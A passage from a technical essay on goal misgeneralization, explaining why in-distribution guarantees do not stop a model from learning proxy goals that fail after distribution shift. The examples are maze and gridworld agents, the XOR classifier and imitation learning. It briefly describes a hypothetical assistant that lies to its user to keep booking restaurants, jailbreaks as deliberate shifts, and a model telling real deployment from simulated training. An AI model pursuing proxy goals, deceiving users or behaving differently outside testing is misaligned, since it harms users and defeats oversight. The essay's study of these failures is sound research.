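Suppose that models h and g give the same output for every input that D can produce. Then

R_D(h) = Σ D(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y) = Σ D(x, y) · ℓ(g(x), y) = R_D(g),

because D gives zero weight to every case on which the outputs differ. So if R_D(h) ≤ b, then R_D(g) ≤ b.

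Reinforcement learning needs a little more care, because a policy's own actions affect which states it meets. D supplies the level, and the policy and the game together produce the rest. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. In a given level, the probability of an episode is

P(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Only the π factors depend on the policy. Suppose a second policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as the first in every state the first can reach on levels from D. Both policies start in the same states. If they are equally likely to be in each state at one step, they are equally likely to be in each state at the next, because they choose actions with the same probabilities. By induction, they give every episode the same probability, so their expected returns are equal.

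The two policies can therefore differ even within the training levels, in states that neither reaches. An agent that always runs right provides no evidence about what it would do if something carried it back to the start.

The argument requires only equal scores, not identical behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on that level is also optimal for the intended goal. Two such policies might take different routes to the coin and still earn the same return. Training on these levels never gives a signal against pursuing the proxy goal optimally, because doing so earns the highest possible return.

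Their first theorem assumes returns from 0 to 1 and defines regret as the shortfall from the best attainable return. A level is distinguishing if some optimal policy for the proxy goal has a regret of more than C on that level. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. If α is zero, a policy can *exactly* maximize expected return in training, yet be optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and have an expected regret there of more than βC. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the policy's expected regret in deployment is more than 0.72 out of a possible 1.

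### Every photograph right, then every photograph wrong

Aaronson and colleagues describe a cat-or-dog classifier. Let a be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let p be 0 if the top-left pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended rule outputs a, while the rival rule outputs a ⊕ p, the "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of a and p is 1.

| Animal | Top-left pixel | Output of the intended rule | Output of the XOR rule |
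|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | Dog | Cat |

Every training photograph has a red pixel, so D covers only the top two rows. Both rules make no mistakes on 10,000 new photographs from D, and the held-out bound of about 0.0003 is correct for both. If a share β of the deployment photographs has a yellow pixel, the intended rule still makes no errors, while the XOR rule has an error rate of exactly β. If every deployment photograph has a yellow pixel, the XOR rule gets all of them wrong, even if the mix of cats and dogs has not changed.

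The XOR rule gets every yellow photograph wrong, but it still tells cats from dogs perfectly. A classifier that could no longer recognize animals would be right about half the time on an even mix of cats and dogs. Swapping the rule's two outputs on yellow photographs would correct it, and because that change is so small, the rule remains capable by the standard of Shah and colleagues. Few people would say that it has a goal, but it fails in the same way as the agent that runs skillfully past the coin.

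The XOR rule is only one of many rules that agree on D and therefore have the same R_D. With a single constant pixel, four rules agree on all the red photographs, since a rule can label the yellow ones correctly, backward, all as cats or all as dogs. With three constant two-valued features, 16,384 rules agree on D, and with ten, more than 10⁶⁰⁰ do.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle about human reasoning in 1946. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, an object is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald anyone has examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements disagree about what emeralds will look like in 2030, so the date has the same role here as the pixel.

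Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Most people consider "green" simpler because the definition of "grue" includes an arbitrary date. But if "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", and would find "green" more contrived. Similarly, one could build a family of classifiers in which the XOR rule is easy to express and the cat-or-dog rule is complicated. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the set of models don't determine whether a learner succeeds after a shift, because that also depends on which rules the learner favors by default.

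A developer could add photographs with yellow pixels, but nobody can collect training data from after deployment. Every training set therefore has a grue-like rival that changes its behavior on a future date. Because such a rival always exists, the argument is very general, but the rival's existence alone is weak grounds for alarm.

### More data, tighter bounds and larger tests

Suppose that someone is unsure whether training has produced the intended policy or the proxy policy, and runs a test on n new cases from D. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are

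(odds before the test) × P(results | intended) / P(results | proxy).

The two policies behave alike on D, so every possible set of results is equally probable under both. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the results don't change the odds. Raising n from 10,000 to a million lowers the zero-error bound from 0.0003 to 0.000003 but leaves the ratio at 1. The same calculation applies to using the training data to decide which of two labeling rules is true. Each additional red photograph is equally probable under the "cat or dog" rule and the XOR rule.

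The two rules' risks in deployment differ by R_D′(proxy) − R_D′(intended), which equals β in the photograph example. The gap does not depend on the sample size or on any of the quantities that make a bound tight. Even a bound that gave R_D exactly would give zero for both rules.

Classifiers with nearly equal in-distribution scores can perform very differently on other data. Aaronson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 2024 census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on data from Texas. They varied a penalty that limits how many of 711 input columns a classifier uses, and scored each classifier by averaging its accuracies for the two income groups. A classifier with about 102 columns scored 87.5 percent on held-out Californians and 86.8 percent on Texans. One with about 702 columns scored 87.6 percent on held-out Californians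 but only 77.3 percent on Texans. The difference between the California scores is smaller than their variation between random splits of the data, and it slightly favors the classifier that did much worse in Texas. These classifiers don't have goals, and they don't agree on every Californian, so the experiment illustrates the general problem rather than goal misgeneralization.

Developers can collect different data. Adding yellow-pixel photographs changes D, which makes step 2 false for the XOR rule and exposes it. But sometimes nobody can supply the missing cases. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. If every training label is right, the model may have learned to report either whether code is correct or what the engineer would think. The two policies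 give different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to detect, so the engineer cannot label that code correctly.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals make the same policies optimal under every training distribution. Suppose the other goal would sometimes lead to very poor results by the intended one. Then a training method that could produce any agent that is optimal in training could produce one that misgeneralizes. This failure remains possible even though they assume exactly optimal behavior on each training distribution, which is stronger than the small average loss a generalization guarantee provides. In the code example, the failure is possible as long as the engineer would make mistakes on some distribution outside training. The outcome is worse if the engineer makes mistakes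 during training and a model can learn to predict them. Every agent that is optimal by the engineer's ratings then reports what the engineer would think. That case is no longer goal misgeneralization, because the feedback itself is wrong.

### Bounds that depend on the model or the algorithm

The zero-error test bound is the same for any model that passes the test. Many other bounds depend on which model the algorithm returns or how it searches. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) notes that a PAC-Bayes bound uses full information about the learning algorithm through the divergence term. One might hope such a bound would favor the intended policy.

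The guarantee can give the two policies different bounds. With the earlier PAC-Bayes bound and 10,000 training cases, if the intended rule takes 100 bits to describe and the XOR rule takes 120, the bounds are about 0.062 and 0.068. Both are valid upper limits on the error rate on red photographs, which is zero for both rules. Because the two rules have equal expected losses, the lower bound also limits the XOR rule's error. The higher bound reflects the XOR rule's longer description and doesn't measure its error on yellow photographs. The proxy policy may even get the tighter bound, since "run to the right" may well take fewer bits to describe than "find the coin and go to it".

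Choosing a better prior doesn't solve the problem. An operation that leaves a classifier's answers on red photographs alone and reverses its answers on yellow ones is invertible, because doing it twice restores the original classifier. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that a PAC-Bayes bound on the generalization gap does not change when one applies the same invertible transformation to both the prior and the learned distribution over models. This operation also leaves the training loss and R_D unchanged, since it alters nothing on D. So, as in Goodman's answer about vocabulary, every prior that favors the intended rule has a mirror image that favors the XOR rule and yields exactly the same guarantee.

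According to *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025), the best guarantee that a given prior allows depends only on how well models drawn from that prior perform, and a good guarantee requires a prior with enough weight on high-performing models. Performance here is measured on the training distribution, so weight on proxy policies improves the guarantee as much as weight on intended ones.

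Margin bounds are tighter for classifiers whose decision boundary lies far from the training cases. Suppose an animal's shape is coded as +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, while the background is +2 in every training photograph of a dog and −2 in every training photograph of a cat. A classifier that uses only the shape has a margin of 1, and one that uses only the background has a margin of 2. Using both, with twice as much weight on the background, gives the largest possible margin. If the backgrounds are swapped in deployment, a dog scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 and is classified as a cat. The maximum-margin classifier then gets every animal wrong, even though its bound was correct throughout. In more realistic cases a large margin may help or harm, and Aaronson and colleagues list its role after a distribution shift as an open problem.

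Stability bounds apply to algorithms whose output hardly changes when one training case is replaced. If the replacement never changes the loss on any case by more than γ, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most γ, on average over samples. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the XOR rule has γ = 0. Its training loss on red photographs is also zero, so it gets the best possible stability bound.

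Researchers can extend PAC-Bayes bounds to a new distribution, but only with an additional assumption. The main assumption behind the algorithm in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) is that most deployment inputs fall within the range the training inputs cover, and a deployment with only yellow pixels violates it.

One exception is that the proof of a bound may contain information about behavior outside D. To prove the bound, a theorist may first show which model an algorithm converges to, such as the maximum-margin classifier. That result describes the model on all inputs, so it may reveal how the model will behave after a shift. In the example with the backgrounds, it would predict the failure. But this information comes from knowing the algorithm's inductive bias, and it is lost when the result is reduced to a bound on R_D.

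### Perfect loss on every possible input

Another objection is that the argument relies on imperfect training. If a model had zero loss on every possible input, however rare, it seems it could not have learned a proxy for the intended goal.

This is correct if each input has exactly one right answer, the answer is the same in deployment, and the model gives it for every input. The model is then the intended rule, and a rival that agrees with it on every input cannot fail on any of them. Zero expected loss under D is a much weaker condition, because it covers only the inputs that D can produce. In the photograph example, D leaves out half of the possible combinations of animal and pixel. For grue, covering every possible input would require observations from the future.

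Even training data that covers every input may not determine the right behavior, because an input often doesn't determine the correct answer. Suppose a pattern on a medical scan appears in 6 percent of patients with a tumor and 4 percent of patients without one. At a training hospital where half the patients have tumors, 60 percent of the scans with this pattern come from patients with tumors, so the best answer is "tumor". At a clinic where only 10 percent of patients have tumors, the figure is 0.1 × 0.06 / (0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.04), or about 14 percent, so the best answer is "no tumor". A model that gives the best answer for every scan at the hospital is therefore wrong on about six in seven of the clinic's scans with this pattern.

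The problem arises even though no real model sees the same scan twice. A model that has learned to treat a group of scans alike has to give the whole group one answer, and the best answer depends on how often each diagnosis occurs in the group.

This is a general failure to adapt to new frequencies, and it can happen without a proxy goal. But it shows that what counts as optimal can depend on the distribution even when no input is new. Reinforcement learning has a further gap because a policy can earn the best possible return without acting well in states it never enters.

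### Assuming that the right rule is available

Some theorems, such as the classic VC bound, assume realizability, which means that the set of models H contains the true rule. The assumption ensures that some model in H makes no errors, but it doesn't remove the rivals. If H contains both the intended rule and the XOR rule, the theorem applies to both, and both satisfy it. If H contained the intended rule and excluded every rival, training would have to find the intended rule, but justifying that exclusion requires knowledge that the data from D do not provide.

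It also matters whether any single rule fits both distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example with evenly spaced points on a line, alternating between training and deployment. All the training points are labeled 0 and all the deployment points are labeled 1. Each available rule assigns 1 to every point below some threshold and 0 to the rest. One rule fits the training points perfectly and another fits the deployment points perfectly, but the rule that is best in training gets nearly every deployment point wrong, however closely the two sets are interleaved.

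A stronger assumption is that one rule in H does well on both distributions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this is still not enough to guarantee low error in deployment, even if every input has the same correct label in training and deployment. In the version in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, the learner receives any number of labeled training cases and unlabeled deployment cases. For many simple sets of rules, including thresholds, there are distributions such that, for every learning method, some labeling makes its deployment error at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

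In the photograph example, suppose all the training pixels are red, all the deployment pixels are yellow, and the true labeling could be either the intended rule or the XOR rule. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so it returns the same classifier. That classifier gets each yellow photograph right under one labeling and wrong under the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and at least one is 1/2 or more.

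The theorem concerns methods that have to work whichever labeling is true. Designers who want the model to call cats "cats" need only a method that favors that rule, and such a method would make no errors here. A particular method can therefore succeed despite the theorem, but its success has to come from something other than the training data and the assumption that a good rule exists.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, reaches a similar conclusion under more favorable conditions. It assumes that a small set of rules contains one that makes no errors in deployment and that the two distributions are closely related. The number of samples required still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

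### What the argument leaves open

The five steps show that a model with an excellent guarantee can fail in deployment, but not how likely it is to fail. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues covers training methods that may produce any agent that is optimal in training, but a real method may be very unlikely to produce some of these agents. Shah and colleagues note that the resulting policy depends on random effects, such as the initial parameter values, as well as on inductive bias.

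No one seriously expects an image classifier to start calling cats dogs because one pixel has turned yellow. Aaronson and colleagues use this example mainly to show that classical theory cannot explain even this trivial success. The same five steps apply to the XOR classifier, which training almost certainly won't produce, and to the agent that runs past the coin, which training did produce. If q is the probability that training produces the proxy policy, and that policy loses an average of c in distinguishing situations, its expected contribution to the loss in deployment is q · β · c. An in-distribution guarantee for a D without distinguishing situations does not restrict q, β or c.

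If D′ equals D, the argument fails. According to step 2, D produces no distinguishing situations, so D′ would contain none either, and step 4 would be false. The guarantee then applies directly to deployment. With a bound of 0.0003 and a loss of 1 per failure, the expected number of failures in a million uses is at most 300, whatever goal the model has learned. If the loss per failure is only 0.1, the same bound allows up to 3,000. The model could still have learned a proxy policy, but only if the situations that expose it are rare or the harm in them is small.

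Some theoretical proposals try to secure this equality by training a model on many simulated worlds and assuming that the real world is drawn from the same distribution. The guarantee would then cover the real world, up to the same small failure rate. The argument would depend entirely on that assumption, which is hard to satisfy for a model that can read the news, since information about current events could let it distinguish the real world from the simulations.

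## When training contains a few situations that tell the goals apart

In the original coin experiment, α was exactly zero because no training level had the coin away from the wall. Most real training data are messier. If a few training levels have the coin elsewhere, an agent that runs past it earns less reward than one that collects it, so the two policies no longer have equal expected losses. When such levels are rare, the difference is small, and a training method or a test can easily miss it.

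### Sorting the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyze this case for games with many levels. Their running example is a version of the cheese maze in which the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in that corner, because every shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the cheese. It is distinguishing if the cheese is somewhere else the mouse can reach, because the mouse can then fully satisfy the proxy goal by going to the corner and staying there, without earning any reward for the cheese.

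Whether a level is distinguishing also depends on its walls. If the mouse can reach the cheese but not the corner, every policy does equally well on the proxy goal, even one that avoids the cheese, so the level is still distinguishing. If the mouse cannot reach the cheese, no policy earns any reward, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is.

A policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can fail on a distinguishing level but doesn't have to, because a level counts as distinguishing if even one such policy has regret greater than C. In the maze with the unreachable corner, for example, a mouse that goes straight to the cheese is also optimal for the proxy goal. If C is greater than zero, some levels fit neither description, because pursuing the proxy goal there leads to some regret, but no more than C.

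A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* has none of these in-between levels, and the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### A near-perfect score with the wrong goal

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so suppose it may return any policy whose expected return on training levels is within ε of the best attainable. Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that, for every α from zero up to ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and has an expected regret there of more than βC.

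The proof constructs such a policy level by level, which is possible because the policy can observe which level it is in. On each non-distinguishing level, choose any behavior that is optimal for the proxy goal. By definition it is also optimal for the intended goal, so it costs nothing. On each distinguishing level, choose a behavior that is optimal for the proxy goal and has a regret of more than C. That regret cannot exceed 1, because returns run from 0 to 1. The expected regret in training is therefore at most

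(1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α ≤ ε,

which training tolerates. In deployment the same policy loses more than C on a share β of the levels and nothing on the others, so its expected regret is more than βC.

For example, if α = ε = 0.001, the policy's training score is within 0.001 of the best possible, so the policy satisfies the guarantee R_D(h) ≤ 0.001.

Unlike when α is zero, perfect optimization would rule out the proxy policy, because a policy with exactly the best training score must behave well on every level that has any chance of appearing in training, including those that distinguish the goals. A policy with that score could still fail on distinguishing levels that never appear in training.

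### How much likelier a rare failure can become

A guarantee on D now has some force in deployment, and the *weight ratio* measures how much. *Domain adaptation*, a 2012 conference paper, asked whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can replace a sample from the right one. Aaronson and colleagues take the weight ratio from that work and apply it to all events. Choose a threshold t, a deployment failure rate small enough to ignore. Then

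ρ(t) = the smallest value of D(E) / D′(E) over all events E with D′(E) ≥ t,

where D(E) and D′(E) are the probabilities of E in training and in deployment. (Strictly, ρ is the greatest lower bound of these ratios.) It always lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.01, no event above the threshold is more than 100 times as likely in deployment as in training.

Now let E be the event that the model makes an error, and suppose that every input has the same correct answer in both distributions. Then D(E) is R_D(h), and D′(E) is R_D′(h). If the deployment error rate is at least t, the definition gives R_D(h) ≥ ρ(t) · R_D′(h), so

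R_D′(h) ≤ R_D(h) / ρ(t).

A deployment error rate below t is small enough to ignore. Whether or not the rate is below t, it is at most the larger of t and R_D(h)/ρ(t).

The threshold prevents one very rare novelty from making the bound useless. Suppose that every event is at least 0.0004 times as likely in training as in deployment, except for one that occurs in one deployment case in 10,000 and never in training. Without a threshold, ρ would be zero. With t = 0.001, at least nine-tenths of the deployment probability of any event that counts comes from other cases, so ρ is at least 0.9 × 0.0004 = 0.00036.

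Suppose that distinguishing cases make up a fraction α = 0.0002 of the training distribution D and β = 0.5 of deployment, and that training and deployment differ only in how often these cases occur. Suppose also that the proxy policy fails on every distinguishing case and on no others. If a developer tests the policy on 10,000 fresh cases from D, it passes them all with probability (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.14. The developer can then certify, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate under D of at most 0.0003. That bound is correct, since the policy's actual error rate under D is 0.0002, but the policy fails half the time in deployment.

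The weight ratio is 0.0002/0.5 = 0.0004 for any threshold up to 0.5, so the certified bound of 0.0003 becomes 0.0003/0.0004 = 0.75. This amplified bound is valid but nearly useless. Most of the looseness comes from D′, not from the inequality. Dividing the proxy policy's exact training error rate by the same ratio gives 0.0002/0.0004 = 0.5, which is the rate at which it fails under D′.

More tests do help, unlike in the case where α is zero:

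| Clean tests on cases from D | Chance that the proxy policy passes them all | Certified error rate under D | Certified error rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.003 | No useful limit |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.0003 | 0.75 |
| 50,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 | 0.15 |
| 750,000 | Below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.000004 | 0.01 |

A clean run of 10,000 tests is also evidence about the goal. The intended policy always passes and the proxy policy passes with probability 0.14, so a clean run raises the odds of the intended policy by a factor of about 7. After 50,000 clean tests, the factor is about 22,000. The certificate improves much more slowly because it has to cover every failure that could become 2,500 times as common, not just this one proxy. Certifying a 1 percent error rate on D′ takes 750,000 clean tests on cases from D, but would take only 300 if the developer could sample from D′ directly.

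Aaronson and colleagues show that the classic VC theorem for learning still holds in deployment if ερ(ε) replaces ε, the acceptable error rate in deployment. The required sample therefore grows by a factor of at least 1/ρ. They add that this result covers few of the cases people care about, because deployment often includes inputs that could never have occurred in training. If such inputs make up more than a fraction ε of deployment, ρ is zero and no amount of training data is enough.

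### How many telling levels training needs

Theorem 1 shows that failure is possible when α is small. We need experiments to find out whether real training methods fail, and at what α.

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different shares of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it in the test, and larger shares helped more. They tested no share between zero and 2 percent, so the result doesn't show how few such levels would have been enough.

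Their mazes with the cheese scattered around the upper right corner were less encouraging. As the region grew from size 1 to 16, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they stopped relying on location only when the region was fairly large. The difference from the coin result is probably because α depends on the proxy, so a training set can contain many levels that count against one proxy and none that count against a similar one. Even a small region puts the cheese outside the exact corner in many training levels. Those levels count against "go to the corner" but not against "go to the upper right and take the cheese there", which works on every one of them.

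Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares in three games, all played in 13-by-13 mazes with randomly placed walls. The first was the cheese-and-corner game. In the second, the mouse had to reach cheese that usually lay on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests on ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests on distinguishing ones. Standard training, known as *domain randomization*, drew fresh levels from a mixture whose α was fixed within each run and ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1 across runs. The researchers then scored each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

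In the corner game and in Keys and Chests, standard training produced goal misgeneralization until α reached about 10 percent. In the dish game, 1 percent was enough to prevent it. Further measurements confirmed that the agents were not simply incompetent. They scored well on ordinary levels, and on the distinguishing levels the mouse reliably reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy score is harder to define, the researchers counted the keys the agent carried.

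According to the published settings, a run in the corner game drew about 1.5 million levels. With displaced cheese on one percent of them (α = 0.01), the mouse practiced on roughly 15,000 such levels and still learned to favor the corner. A held-out test of 10,000 fresh levels would contain about 100 more. Scoring those levels separately would reveal the problem, but the overall average could easily hide it. Random walls made the cheese unreachable on about 18 percent of the ordinary levels, so even a perfect mouse would fail nearly one level in five. Only someone who knew the best attainable score would notice an extra failure on one level in a hundred.

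Two follow-up experiments in the dish game suggest what sets the threshold. In one, the agent trained for up to 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. At α = 0.001, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing, as one would expect if longer training lowers ε. At smaller values of α, the extra training helped less and less.

The other experiment changed the agent's input. The main version of the game encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position only once, to bias the agent toward the proxy. When both positions appeared once, standard training was fairly robust even at small α. The share of levels that tell the goals apart that training needs therefore depends on how easily the network learns the proxy, and the threshold from one game is a poor guide to the threshold in another. It also depends on the training method, since methods that search for high-regret levels often needed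 a smaller share.

### Why an average hides severity

Returns in Theorem 1 run from 0 to 1, so failing completely on a level adds at most that level's probability to a policy's expected loss. If distinguishing situations make up 0.0002 of training, or one case in 5,000, the worst possible behavior in all of them adds at most 0.0002. If the loss function counts every failure as 1, a disaster adds no more to the expected loss than an equally frequent trivial mistake.

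The developer could instead use a loss that measures harm. Suppose that an ordinary mistake by an automated payments system costs $10 and the worst possible one costs $10 million. The bounds need losses between 0 and 1, so the developer divides every cost by 10 million. After ten thousand clean tests, the developer can still certify an expected loss of at most 0.0003, but that now means an average of $3,000 per payment. Certifying an average of $1 would take about 30 million clean tests. The developer has to either ignore severity or accept a loose bound.

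Weighting failures by harm can help more in training. If the penalty for a failure could be K instead of 1, the condition in the theorem would become αK ≤ ε, so a large enough K would push the proxy policy's shortfall above ε even when distinguishing levels are rare. But this works only for harms that the designers foresaw well enough to penalize, in situations that training includes.

Severity matters especially for goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent risks only accidents. Existing definitions don't grade these outcomes by severity. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define when a policy is goal-directed but not how low its reward must be to count as low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the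 constant C as a cutoff, but on a scale that ends at 1, it cannot distinguish missing a piece of cheese from something far worse.

### Whether modern training data are broad enough

Large language models learn from such varied material that it plausibly includes cases that distinguish almost any simple proxy from the intended goal. Even if the fraction of cases that do so is only α = 0.0002, ten million training cases would include about 2,000 of them. This is a reasonable response to the concern raised by the original coin experiment, in which a single feature of the game never varied.

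Some evidence suggests that training on more kinds of misleading examples can help even against a proxy that training never exposed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studies models that answer questions about images and sometimes rely on spurious correlations, which are features that usually accompany the right answer without determining it. The researchers fine-tuned two such models, Llama-3.2-11B-vision-instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-instruct, on datasets that included anywhere from none to all of a set of misleading examples, with ordinary examples filling the rest. They then tested the models on kinds of spurious correlation that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The models did better on these new kinds when fine-tuning had covered more kinds. However, their accuracy on ordinary images fell, perhaps because they had been using shortcuts to do well on them.

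Broad data can still contain narrow regularities. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate particular sentence structures with particular subject areas, even after training on large amounts of text and many rounds of further training and alignment. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that the open language model Tülu3 tends to add "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part mathematics problems because a subset of its fine-tuning data did so. When the researchers removed the phrase from all of those examples, the model never used it. Changing the proportion of examples that contained the phrase changed how often the model used it.

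A stray phrase is very different from a goal, but the experiment shows a limit on what distinguishing cases can do when a model learns by imitation. In the maze, a single level with the cheese away from the corner counts against going to the corner. But a model imitating examples that include the phrase half the time fits them best by producing it half the time, so counterexamples make the phrase rarer without eliminating it.

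How the data vary matters too. CoinRun's training levels were already diverse, but Langosco and colleagues conclude that preventing the failure took a different kind of diversity. The later training stages that shape a language model's conduct may be narrower than its original training text. Claude 4's safety training, for instance, was almost entirely chat. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of such stages determines behavior in new settings. To study this, it tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each, rather than on held-out samples from the training distribution.

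Training situations that tell the goals apart also need correct feedback. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. For instance, adding subtly flawed code to the training data won't help if the engineer who labels it misses the flaws.

Relying on the breadth of the training data to make a guarantee carry over to deployment means assuming a value for ρ. For example, 10,000 tests without a failure can certify a deployment failure rate of at most 1 percent only if ρ at that threshold is at least 0.03, which means that no failure above the threshold can be more than about 33 times as common in deployment as in training. Inspecting the training data alone cannot confirm this, however varied the data are, because ρ also depends on D′.

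## How deployment comes to differ from training

An in-distribution guarantee carries over to deployment when D′ equals D, so arguing against relying on it requires a reason to expect the two to differ. Sometimes the world changes after the model is trained. In other cases the model's own actions lead it into situations that training did not contain, and then nobody can describe D′ without knowing how the model will behave.

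### Changes from outside

Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" led to the same bookings. Once the pandemic starts, Alice wants video calls, but an assistant with the goal of booking restaurants keeps reserving tables. In the imagined dialogue, it falsely tells Alice that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

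A major world war, or the replacement of ordinary computers by quantum ones, would also change something that stayed fixed throughout training. Shah and colleagues add that in a world with many powerful AI systems, one such change might cause a few to fail, and those failures would change the conditions the others face.

Less dramatic changes can matter too. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites work by Zech and colleagues in which pneumonia detectors trained on X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the first. The held-out test accurately estimated performance at the first hospital but overestimated it at the others.

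Some users cause a shift on purpose by searching for unusual wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get language models to comply with harmful requests the models were trained to refuse. Because these users look for failures, a failure that is very rare among ordinary requests can become common in deployment.

### Monsters and trees

The agent helps cause the shift in Monster Gridworld, one of Shah and colleagues' two grid games. The grid is 14 by 14 and starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple. The monsters chase it, and it loses a point when one catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys the shield and the monster. The best policy concentrates on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

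The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always preferred shields would do well in the shortest episodes. In longer episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made further shields useless. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields anyway and gathered fewer apples than the agent trained on 200-step episodes.

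With the monsters gone, the 25-step agent did turn toward apples to some extent, so its goal lay somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended one. Its training data contained evidence against always preferring shields, since it ate some apples and was never rewarded for collecting a shield. The agent trained on 100 steps had seen grids without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

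An ordinary held-out test would have used new grids and stopped after 25 steps, when collecting shields still made sense. The designers caused part of the shift by running longer episodes, and the agent's skill caused the rest. A less skilled agent might still have faced monsters at step 150, so its shields would still have been useful. The share of distinguishing situations in deployment, β, therefore depends on the policy and can rise as the policy becomes more competent.

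In Tree Gridworld the shift happens while the agent is still learning. The agent gains a point for each tree it chops on a 10-by-10 grid that holds at most ten trees. When there are n trees, and n is below ten, a new one appears with probability

r = max(r_min, 0.3 · ln(1 + n) / ln 11).

The tree respawn rate is about 0.29 with nine trees left and 0.09 with one. With none left it is r_min, which is one in a million. The best policy is to chop slowly when trees are scarce. The agent learns continually and nobody resets the grid, so its training data are everything that has happened to it so far.

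At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid stayed nearly full of trees. At this stage, getting better at chopping always helped, whether the goal was to chop sustainably or as fast as possible. As the agent's skill grew, its reward rose to a peak, and then the agent cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the game it was playing. A long period of almost no reward followed. Eventually the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, the forest grew back, and it settled into sustainable chopping.

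With r_min set to zero, the agent again cut down every tree, and this time never recovered. Its learning method and correct reward were the same as before, but with no trees left to chop, it had nothing more to learn from.

Calling this goal misgeneralization takes some interpretation, because the agent had never had to practice restraint. Shah and colleagues say it was able to chop at a given speed, which is all that the intended goal requires. Whether or not the label fits, the agent's good performance on all its past experience gave no warning that its improvement would soon harm the forest.

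### How small errors compound

A learned policy rarely behaves exactly like the one it is meant to match, even on training levels, and a tiny difference can start a distribution shift.

The standard example is imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. The training distribution consists of the states the expert visits, but once the learner acts on its own, its choices determine which states it visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

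Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert at step t, in the states that the expert reaches. If the average of these probabilities is ε, they add up to Tε. Now start the learner and the expert in the same state, with the same luck. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states and pay the same costs. The chance that their first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t. From then on the learner may be in states that no demonstration covered, where the guarantee places no limit on its errors, so it can lose up to 1 on each remaining step, or T at most. Adding up over all the steps gives

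extra cost ≤ ε₁T + ε₂T + … + ε_T·T = T · Tε = T²ε.

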